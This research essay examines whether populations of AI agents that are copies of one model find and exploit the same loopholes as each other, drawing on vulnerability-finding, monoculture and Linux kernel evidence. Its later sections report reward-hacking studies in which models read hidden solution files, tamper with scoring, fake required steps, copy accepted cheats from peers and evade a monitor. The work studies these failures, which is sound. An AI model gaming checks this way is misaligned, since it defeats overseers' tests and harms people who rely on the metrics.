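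Individual researchers quickly ran out of finds within one program. The frequency of a person's k-th find fell as k^−1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times rarer than a first. When Maillart and colleagues counted each person's finds across all the programs, the frequency fell much more slowly, as about k^−1.05, and a tenth find was only 11 times rarer. They conclude that each researcher has a particular set of skills and habits, and soon finds the bugs those can uncover in one piece of software. On this view, researchers complement each other, and a company gains more from recruiting new people than from keeping those who have already done well.

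This is what we'd expect if people have blind spots, but other explanations fit too. The data are observational, and Maillart and colleagues could not measure how much time each researcher spent. They found that new programs draw reports away from existing ones, so a researcher may leave a program because a new one has easier bugs. They also didn't measure how the researchers differed from one another.

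The exponent of 1.10 is weak evidence for diversity. If people search independently, a group cannot be expected to find more distinct bugs than its members would find in total working alone. Perfect diversity, with no overlap, would therefore give an exponent of 1 for researchers of equal ability, and anything higher needs another cause. Maillart and colleagues suggest that researchers attract and influence each other. Larger or buggier products might also attract more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if all the researchers were alike. Because the data consist of paid rewards, they also seem to leave out people who searched and found nothing, which would push the exponent toward 1 however much the others overlapped.

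### What AI models find in code

By 2026, AI models were finding many security bugs. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* reports that the security company found 75 flaws in its own products in a month, up from the usual five to ten, after it began using restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its product chief, Lee Klarich, said the two firms' models were similarly powerful but tended to find different types of flaws, and recommended using several models in parallel. The coverage argument predicts this difference, and Klarich had unusual access to both firms' models. But the article doesn't report how many flaws each model found or how much their findings overlapped.

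A small public comparison also suggests that different models find different problems. *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes asking three generally available models to check the same piece of software. They reported 15, 13 and 13 problems. One model flagged that unsafe content could appear on a screen or in a report, and another flagged a function that could erase data and a way to tamper with file locations. The similar totals are a poor measure of quality because the first model split related problems into separate findings and the models' safety controls blocked some of the output.

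The larger problem is that each model ran only once. Japan AISI notes that the same model can give different findings when asked again, so some of the differences between models could be luck. Separating luck from method requires running the same model several times to see how much its findings vary.

Snyk (2026) tested five setups of Anthropic's Claude models, which newer models have since replaced. Each setup checked ten small JavaScript projects five times with the same instructions. Snyk used the 44 findings from the conventional code scanner it sells as the reference list. Of the 161 model findings that did not match the list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Findings that matched were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs.

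Many of the unmatched findings may be false alarms, and a population gains nothing from producing different false alarms, so the first of these figures doesn't prove that copies of one model search in different places. (Some of the unmatched findings are probably real. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and the company now considers it a likely gap in its product.) The steady findings are more informative. If a model that finds a real bug once nearly always finds it again, it probably has little chance of finding the bugs it missed, and further runs will mostly repeat the first. In all five runs on the largest project, one setup missed every listed flaw that lets users reach files outside the permitted folder. This suggests a blind spot, though five runs are too few to prove one.

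Repeated runs of one model may differ more on harder targets. PentesterLab (2026) summarizes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs combined found substantially more of them than one run did. These were confirmed flaws, so false alarms can't explain the gain. Snyk's projects were small, and many of their flaws were familiar kinds that a model either recognizes or doesn't. In a large codebase, two runs may look at different files and so find different bugs. Copies of one model might therefore find more of the loopholes in a complicated metric than Snyk's results suggest, at least when a copy misses a loophole because it didn't look in the right place.

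### Can copies make up for it by coordinating?

Anthropic tested a way to get copies of a model to look in different places, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Forty-five agents received identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual computer and could write on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. For comparison, agents running the same model worked separately, each on an assigned section of the projects' core code.

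With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate agents found 21. Most of that gap has little to do with coordination. The group used 27 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model processes), while the separate agents used 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the core code, where the separate agents weren't told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities per token.

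Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Those 12 are a small share of the 266 but more than half of the 21 that the separate agents found. If the two searches were independent and every bug was equally easy to find, finding 12 of those 21 suggests that the group had found about 57% of the vulnerabilities in the core code, or about 130 out of 230. The true share is probably lower, because easy bugs tend to turn up in both searches. With so many bugs left, two searches would miss many of each other's finds even if they used the same method. So the small overlap is not good evidence that coordination made the copies search differently.

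The agents' behavior is better evidence for that. They built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability and searched where they expected to find the most. Fuzzers can't do this. A copy of AFL uses the same strategy whatever the other copies are doing, while an AI agent can read that another agent is checking the login code and work on something else. Coordination could therefore remove much of the duplication among copies and give them some of the benefits that the fuzzers got from sharing inputs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack that might have failed without the exploits that agents shared on a message board.

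However, a forum doesn't guarantee that copies will divide up the work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, even though they could communicate. Agents pursuing similar projects also ran into similar failures. Even when copies do divide up the work, they still share the same blind spots.

Anthropic didn't test a group of different models, so its experiment can't show whether coordination replaces diversity. The closest to a direct test is still the fuzzer experiment, in which four copies of one fuzzer found 34 bugs and four different fuzzers found 60, with the fuzzers in each group sharing their inputs.

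## How alike are AI agents in practice?

A mix of AI models has an advantage over copies of one model only if the copies often repeat each other and different models do so less often. Researchers have measured both kinds of similarity, mostly by comparing models' answers and mistakes.

### Copies of one model

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* asked 301 people and 16 language models to name simple things on 12 topics, such as a city, a color or a month. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In the other two, participants earned a reward if their answer matched an unseen partner's, or if it differed. People could win a dollar, while the models' instructions only promised a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times per condition, with no memory of its other answers, so the researchers could calculate how often two copies of a model would give the same answer.

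| How often two answers matched | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model adjusted to the incentives, but they matched far more often than people in every condition. When matching lost them the reward, they still matched 27% of the time on average, nearly seven times the human rate. The rate varied widely between models, from 93% for copies of Gemma 3, a Google model, to 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

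The number of distinct answers is more like coverage. Without a reward for differing, 50 copies of a model gave about 5 different answers per question on average, and 50 people gave about 19. With the reward, the copies gave about 13 and the people about 30. If loophole hunting works the same way, copies that ignore each other might try only a quarter as many ideas as the same number of people, and a reason to try different ideas would narrow the gap but not close it.

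When the researchers asked for lists, the models produced far more valid answers than they had used. Their written reasoning also tended to include the right strategy, which is to pick something obscure, but copies seem to pick the same obscure things. With no incentive, 78% of the models' answers to the color question were blue. With a reward for differing, 26% were teal and 14% were chartreuse. Purple, the most popular color among people in that condition, got only 12%. AI sellers that all skip the most obvious trick might also all move on to the same second one. This is a milder problem than being unable to think of other options, because a copy that can name an option may eventually try it.

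Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, made copies match less often, but even at the highest setting people were better at differing. Giving each copy a persona with the age, occupation and education of one of the human participants also reduced matches, but people were still better at differing. Telling copies that they faced an identical copy lowered the match rate by only two percentage points.

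Changing the procedure worked better. When each copy listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, two copies matched 12% of the time. When only one copy did this and the other followed the ordinary instructions to differ, they matched 4% of the time, the same as two people. So someone who runs many copies of a model could probably get some of the benefits of diversity by giving them different procedures.

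These were easy questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Copies may vary more on hard problems, as they seemed to in Aikido's tests on real vulnerabilities.

### Different models, same mistakes

Pairing two different models cut the match rate from 27% to 8% when the models were rewarded for differing. With no incentive, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 58% to 36%, and two models from different companies still resembled each other more than two people did. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* cites several papers that also found that models give similar answers to open-ended requests, including *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues (2025).

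Two good models will agree on most right answers however different they are, so their wrong answers are better evidence of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

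When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the second, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared base architecture 8. A shared company therefore increases agreement, but not always by much, and a population can be more uniform than its list of suppliers suggests. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

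Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, and a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key would lead them to the same answer even if they had little else in common. This is Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs. The equivalent loophole would be one so well hidden that every kind of model overlooks it.

### Programs written by AI agents

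Agents' work is very different from choosing among a few options. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the original student programmers. They gave five coding tools running 23 models the same specification for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. They then ran each of these programs on a million random inputs.

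If the 48 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times. This happened 429 times.

Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is only possible if 16 of the 21 programs had identical sets of failures. Identical failures were only slightly less common in pairs from different tools (55%) than in pairs from the same tool (65%).

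The most common mistake was in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. Later analysis of the original experiment had also traced many of the students' shared failures to geometry. Some of the programs' other errors came from an ambiguity in the specification that would mislead both people and AI agents.

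However, all 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the preliminary tests were free of failures, compared with 16 of the other 37. Each combination of tool, model and language ran only once, so luck can't be ruled out, though 11 out of 11 would be unlikely by luck alone. If agents miss loopholes in the same way they make this mistake, adding one particular kind of agent to the population could matter a lot, while adding several others would change little.

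Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and had each group decide by majority vote. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting didn't remove the common mistake, because two programs that share it outvote the third. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

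### Traders that lean the same way

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how similar language models' financial decisions are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario, then used a regression to remove the part of its trades that the gap explained. They call that part corrective because buying an underpriced asset pushes its price toward its true value. The remainder was each model's tendency to trade too much or too little in particular situations, and they measured how strongly these tendencies correlated between models.

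The correlation rose with the average capability of the two models. General capability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 47% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on which capability score was used. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

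The finding about capability is fairly credible because Kim and colleagues found something similar with hundreds of models. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide. The weakest models may also have correlated less simply because their answers were noisier.

The finding about providers is weaker because the models came from four companies and only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. A test with so few pairs could easily miss an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found.

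The researchers then built a simulated market for one asset, with language models trading alongside random traders. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. When the models received accurate information, the average gap between price and true value shrank as models replaced more of the random traders. With only models trading, the average gap ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, and the models that traded most aggressively on the gap did best. Similar behavior helped here because the models were all moving the price toward the true value.

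In another version, every trader saw eight comments each round saying that the stated value was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower estimate. The pricing error now grew with the share of traders that were models. When all the traders were models, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price toward its true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so.

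This shows how badly agents can do when they all believe the same false report, but not whether a mix of models would have done better, because each market contained only one kind. The comments also told the traders what to do, so some of the damage may have come from obedience more than from similar reasoning.

Ross and colleagues separate two sources of correlation in their mathematics: the training and design that models in a family share, and what all the agents see or experience. Mixing families reduces only the first. On the rating platform, different models may search for loopholes differently, but every seller who reads a public post explaining how to exploit one would learn the same method.

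### How many independent agents is that?

A standard formula turns a correlation into a number of agents. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the population grows, and the second doesn't. If the agents were independent, M of them would have an average error with variance σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

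M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In the trading scenarios, the variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten such agents then count as 1.9 independent ones and 100 count as about 2.1. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. (Averaging five responses per scenario removed some of each model's randomness, so the correlation between single trades would be lower and the effective number somewhat higher.)

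The result also depends on how error is defined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all the models. Two forecasters who always answered about 50%, with a little independent noise, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

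The formula is only a rough guide for searching. It describes how well errors cancel in an average, but coverage depends on how often all the agents miss the same loophole, and the correlation between pairs of agents doesn't determine that.

Suppose there are two populations in which each agent finds half of a metric's loopholes on average. In the first, half of the loopholes are easy and half are hard, and each agent has an 85% chance of finding an easy one and a 15% chance of finding a hard one. In the second, a third of the loopholes are blind spots for every agent, and each agent has a 75% chance of finding any of the rest. The correlation between two agents is about 0.5 in both populations, so by the formula, 100 agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, which would find 75% of the loopholes. In fact, 100 agents from the first population will almost certainly find all of them,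 while the second population can't find more than 67%, however many agents it has.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows a similar gap with real models. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, which is what 5 or 6 firms would produce if they ranked applicants randomly and independently. With 20 such firms, the figure would be about 0.3%. But the models' errors on these résumés had a correlation of about 0.65, and at that correlation the formula treats 20 agents as equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

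The two calculations don't measure quite the same thing, since one uses whole rankings and the other uses differences from human ratings. Some applicants were also presumably such a poor match for the job that even very different firms would have turned them down. Still, the comparison suggests that extra agents can keep adding finds after they stop improving an average. The formula probably understates how well a population of similar agents searches, unless the agents share complete blind spots.

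### Do different models find the same exploits?

None of these studies measured whether two agents find the same loopholes, the question that matters most here. Agents can make the same mistakes in geometry and still cheat in different ways. Research on reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits the metric that scores it, gives partial evidence.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text-based games. Models could open a hidden file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read an opponent's private instructions or secretly add text to what the opponent sees. Each of 12 models played five separate series of three rounds in each game. The table gives the share of series in which a model used the loophole at least once, for six of the models and the average of all 12.

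| Model | Hidden solution | Code bug | Reading instructions | Adding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 24% | 40% | 27% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Average of all 12 | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

The models had some habits in common. All but Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the code bug in at least 28% of series, and most rarely or never used the text loophole, which involved adding text to an opponent's view. Gemini rarely used the bug but accounted for about two-thirds of recorded uses of the text loophole. Seven of the 12 models never used that loophole. A population made up of any one of those seven would apparently not have used it, but adding Gemini would have changed that. Models from the same company also differed,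 as the two OpenAI models in the table show.

These differences resemble the complementary strengths that the case for diversity assumes, but the rates don't show whether a model that never used a loophole failed to find it or found it and declined to use it. The samples are also small, with 25 series per model for the code bug.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorted the exploits of 13 models into six broad categories. The models' main exploits seemed to follow training method more than company. Four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rarely cheated, and when they did, they mainly looked up answers in files the task had left exposed. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1-Zero mostly skipped or faked required steps and tampered with the scoring. These four had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and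 learns from the resulting scores. R1-Zero shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, one of the four that rarely cheated, but their main exploits differed.

If this pattern holds, adding models with different training could make a population more diverse, even if they come from one company, while combining reasoning models from two companies might add little diversity. There is little evidence about the models that rarely cheated, since DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%. The categories are also too broad to show whether models share an exploit. Two models that both tamper with the scoring may change different files, so a keeper who fixes one weakness may leave the other open.

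Comparing which loopholes different models find first has been even harder. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trains models with rewards from an AI judge and records which family of loopholes the model starts to exploit first. But it mainly varies the judge and the set of problems, and its runs share a few starting models, so it is better suited to comparing metrics than to comparing kinds of agent.

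The public dataset *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) may be the best material for a direct comparison. Bercovich and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass automated tests without doing the intended work, and collected 3,632 successful exploits on 331 tasks. Asking for exploits should reduce the effect of differences in the models' willingness to cheat, but it doesn't remove it completely. Claude solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, and Gemini in only 38 of 2,163. A monitoring model that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning had more trouble detecting Gemini's exploits than GPT-5.4's, which Bercovich and colleagues take as a sign that the models cheat in different styles.

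They don't report how often two models used the same exploit on the same task, or how often two runs of one model did. Someone could calculate both rates from the published runs. The difference between them would be a much better estimate of what a second model adds than any correlation between wrong answers.

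## What happens when many copies of one model find the same exploit?

The main worry about homogeneous populations is that all 100 sellers may exploit the same loophole in the same week. This risk has little to do with how many loopholes they find in total. The closest theory is about algorithmic monoculture, and most of it is about how firms hire.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

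Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking, including the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

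Under certain conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm prefers to use whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if they both kept their evaluators. Suppose one firm uses an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human. The other firm does better with its own evaluator, because if it hires second, a fresh opinion is worth more than the algorithm's second choice. This advantage shrinks as the algorithm improves, until the other firm does equally well with either. But its competitor is now choosing more accurately than a human would, and so leaves weaker applicants behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm then gets very slightly better, both firms will prefer to use it, but the improvement is too small to make up for the loss.

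The loss is small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one with three applicants, the people hired are worth about 4% less than they would be if both firms used humans. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. In one standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm has no effect, because a fresh opinion is worth exactly as much as the algorithm's second choice.

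In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculate how large the loss can be when each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest. Together, the firms get at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms and rankings there are, as long as every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can be arbitrarily biased, the loss has no limit.

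### Loopholes are less exclusive than jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the main objections to monoculture and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. An applicant that every firm ranks second can still get a job at the second firm to hire.

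Another objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that a single algorithm gives everybody the same target to game. They answer that an applicant who faces many algorithms can pick one firm and game that firm's algorithm. They add that a single algorithm that averages many different scores might discourage gaming, because a trick that raises only one score barely moves the average. But this debate is about the number of metrics, and our sellers all face one metric whether they are copies or not.

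Hedden and Raghavan take arguments about exploration more seriously. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has paid better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they may abandon it for good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, several groups that keep their results to themselves are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option than one group that shares everything. The same could happen to sellers choosing among tricks. A population that pools its results might settle on the first trick that pays and never test a better one enough to recognize it. However, the separate groups in the proof all choose by the same rule, so this is an argument against sharing results and only indirectly an argument for using different models.

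The loss in the hiring model arises because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas many agents can usually use the same loophole. If one seller earns good ratings on small sales and then cheats on a large one, 99 others can still do the same. So the sellers probably don't suffer the loss that the firms do. But part of the defense of monoculture also no longer applies, because it relies on firms having to move on to other applicants once somebody has hired their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit with the example of film awards, which could all go to one actor. Loopholes are like these awards, since sellers don't have to switch to a different one when others have already used it.

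The incentive to adopt the shared algorithm is the part of the theory that carries over best. If one AI agent earns higher ratings than the rest, each seller gains by using it, whatever the other sellers do, and the population becomes homogeneous without anyone planning it. This may happen even if the sellers buy from different companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) counts systems that merely share components, such as a dataset or an underlying model, as a form of monoculture. The guarantee that firms lose at most half doesn't help here, because it covers only the firms' own gains, and most of the harm falls on customers when sellers exploit a rating score.

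### The tolerance decides which population is worse

Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 0.1 probability of exploiting a metric before the keeper's next inspection. If the agents act independently, about ten will exploit it, and the probability that more than five do is 94%. If they all behave identically, either all 100 exploit it or none does, so the probability that more than five do is 10%. A metric that breaks when more than 5% of agents exploit it is therefore much less likely to break with identical agents.

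With a tolerance of 50%, the order reverses. The probability that more than 50 independent agents exploit the metric is less than one in a trillion trillion, while for agents that act as one it is still 10%. The order switches when the tolerance rises from 13 to 14 agents, because more than 13 independent agents exploit the metric 12% of the time, and more than 14 do so only 7% of the time.

The average number of exploiters is ten in both cases. The populations differ in how much that number varies. If p is each agent's probability of exploiting the metric, N the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' behavior, the variance of the exploiting share is

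p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

This is the earlier formula for an average of correlated errors, with p(1 − p) as the variance for a single agent. With p = 0.1 and N = 100, the standard deviation of the share is 3 percentage points for independent agents and 30 for identical ones. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 10 points, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

When the share of agents exploiting the metric varies more, it is more likely to exceed a tolerance well above the average and less likely to exceed one below the average. So the comparison also depends on how common exploiting is. If p were 0.6, more than 50 agents would exploit the metric 97% of the time with independent agents and 60% of the time with identical ones.

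Most real populations fall between these extremes. Suppose the 100 agents run several models in equal numbers, all copies of a model behave identically, and the models act independently, again with p = 0.1.

| Population | More than 5 exploit | More than 30 exploit | More than 50 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 models, 50 agents each | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 models, 25 agents each | 34% | 5% | 0.4% |
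| 10 models, 10 agents each | 65% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 100 independent agents | 94% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

With a tolerance of 30%, going from one model to two nearly doubles the risk, because either model's 50 copies are enough to exceed the tolerance. With four models, the risk is about half what it is with one. In this example, diversity protects the metric only if each model's share of the population is below the tolerance. A market with two dominant models could therefore be more fragile than a market with one.

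A real metric's tolerance depends on how people use it. On our platform, sellers near the top of the list get most of the business. If an exploit reliably lifts a seller to the top, ten exploiters can fill the first ten places, and most customers will never see an honest seller. The ranking's tolerance might then be 10% or less, and independent agents would break it more often than identical ones. By contrast, the penalty for false product claims that Yang and colleagues proposed works until liars outnumber merchants who are nearly honest. A few independent exploiters are unlikely to break a metric like that, and the main danger is a large block of agents starting to lie together.

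The tolerance matters less for total harm. If every exploiter does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is the same in both populations, since each has ten exploiters on average. Identical agents are expected to do more damage only if harm grows faster than the number of exploiters, for example because customers abandon the platform once cheating becomes common.

### Duplicate bug reports in Linux

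All of this assumes the correlation. Some of the most direct evidence that people with the same AI tools find the same things at the same time comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers run a private mailing list for security bugs so they can fix serious flaws before attackers hear of them.

In March 2026, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau said that the Linux security list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most described real bugs, but many people were reporting the same ones. Because the list was private, they couldn't see what others had already sent in.

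On May 6, Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, proposed that developers treat any security bug found by AI as public. Another contributor objected that this would draw attention to bugs that very few people knew about. Tarreau (2026) replied in a May 8 email, *Documentation*, that such bugs were no longer secret. In the previous week, there had been about one duplicate report a day, and some bugs had two duplicates. He had also asked an AI model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code, and it found a recently published bug without any hint from him. He argued that if one language model has found a bug, somebody else using one will probably find it too, and criminals may have been exploiting it for weeks.

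The project adopted the rule later that month. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug, which developers can request privately. In a post reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), Torvalds pointed developers to the new rule. He called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

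This is good evidence that simultaneous discovery happens outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how strong the correlation is. If the list was still getting five to ten reports a day in May, one duplicate a day means 10–20% of reports were duplicates, so most were new even though many people were using similar tools. But the kernel is enormous, and people who searched it in unrelated ways would probably submit duplicates much less often. Some of the overlap may have come from the people more than the tools, since they may have been looking at the same recently changed code or may all have started work when a new model came out. Nobody seems to have compared duplicates between users of the same model with duplicates between users of different models.

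Tarreau's argument can be put in terms of correlation. If each agent has found a loophole with probability p, and the correlation between two agents is ρ, then once we know that one agent has found it, the probability that any particular other agent has found it too is

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, the chance that another seller knows the loophole, given that one does, is 10% if the agents are independent and 55% if their correlation is 0.5. Among the other 99 sellers, we would expect about 10 to know it in the first case and about 54 in the second. Catching one seller is therefore a sign of a much bigger problem in a homogeneous population, but it is also more useful to a keeper who can act on it.

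### All refuse or all cheat

The people who reported the kernel bugs didn't use them against anyone. Whether copies of a model use an exploit they all know depends on their willingness, which they also share, at least in part. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents could pass a faulty test only by cheating. Vaid ran 17 of these experiments, with more than 20,000 agents in all.

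In one experiment, copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds. Each agent could read a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labeled as accepted or not by the system. In the first round the record was empty, so no agent could copy a cheat. Even so, 133 of the 408 agents cheated, which shows that copies with the same instructions can make different choices.

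Most of this early cheating seems to have come from one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence. A few words from the operator can therefore make every copy more likely to cheat, a source of correlation unrelated to searching.

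Once the record contained cheats, the copies stopped differing much. Nearly all the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing a cheat. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna agents, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 agents cheated the least of the three before they saw a cheat, but nearly as often as Luna agents afterwards. A keeper who tests models one at a time could easily miss this change.

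Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer decided which code to accept, it approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code in the record still showed agents a method that worked, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to measure how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated in that later round instead of 30%.

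In these networks, agents came to act alike by copying each other, which is slower than simultaneous discovery. A metric with a tolerance of 20% would have failed within four rounds, and the warnings would have kept it working for at least four. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

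These experiments planted the first cheat in most cases and never combined different models in one team, so predictions about mixed populations are partly inference. Suppose that one in five models is willing to exploit a loophole and the rest always refuse. If 100 sellers all use the same randomly chosen model, there is an 80% chance that none is willing and a 20% chance that all are. If they use five randomly chosen models in equal numbers, the chance that at least one model is willing rises to 67%. The expected number of willing sellers is 20 in both cases, but the mixed population is more than three times as likely to contain a first cheat.

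How far that first cheat spreads depends on how the other models respond. If they respond as the OpenAI models did, most of the population may soon be cheating, including agents that would never have started on their own. If they respond like Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied a cheat, the cheating stays with the sellers that started it. A mixed population seems most at risk when a few of its models cheat spontaneously and many others rarely start but readily copy.

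A uniform population of a model that refuses to cheat might be the safest of all, but such a population is hard to identify in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all 84 cases, which is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, 100 independent copies would include at least one cheat 97% of the time.

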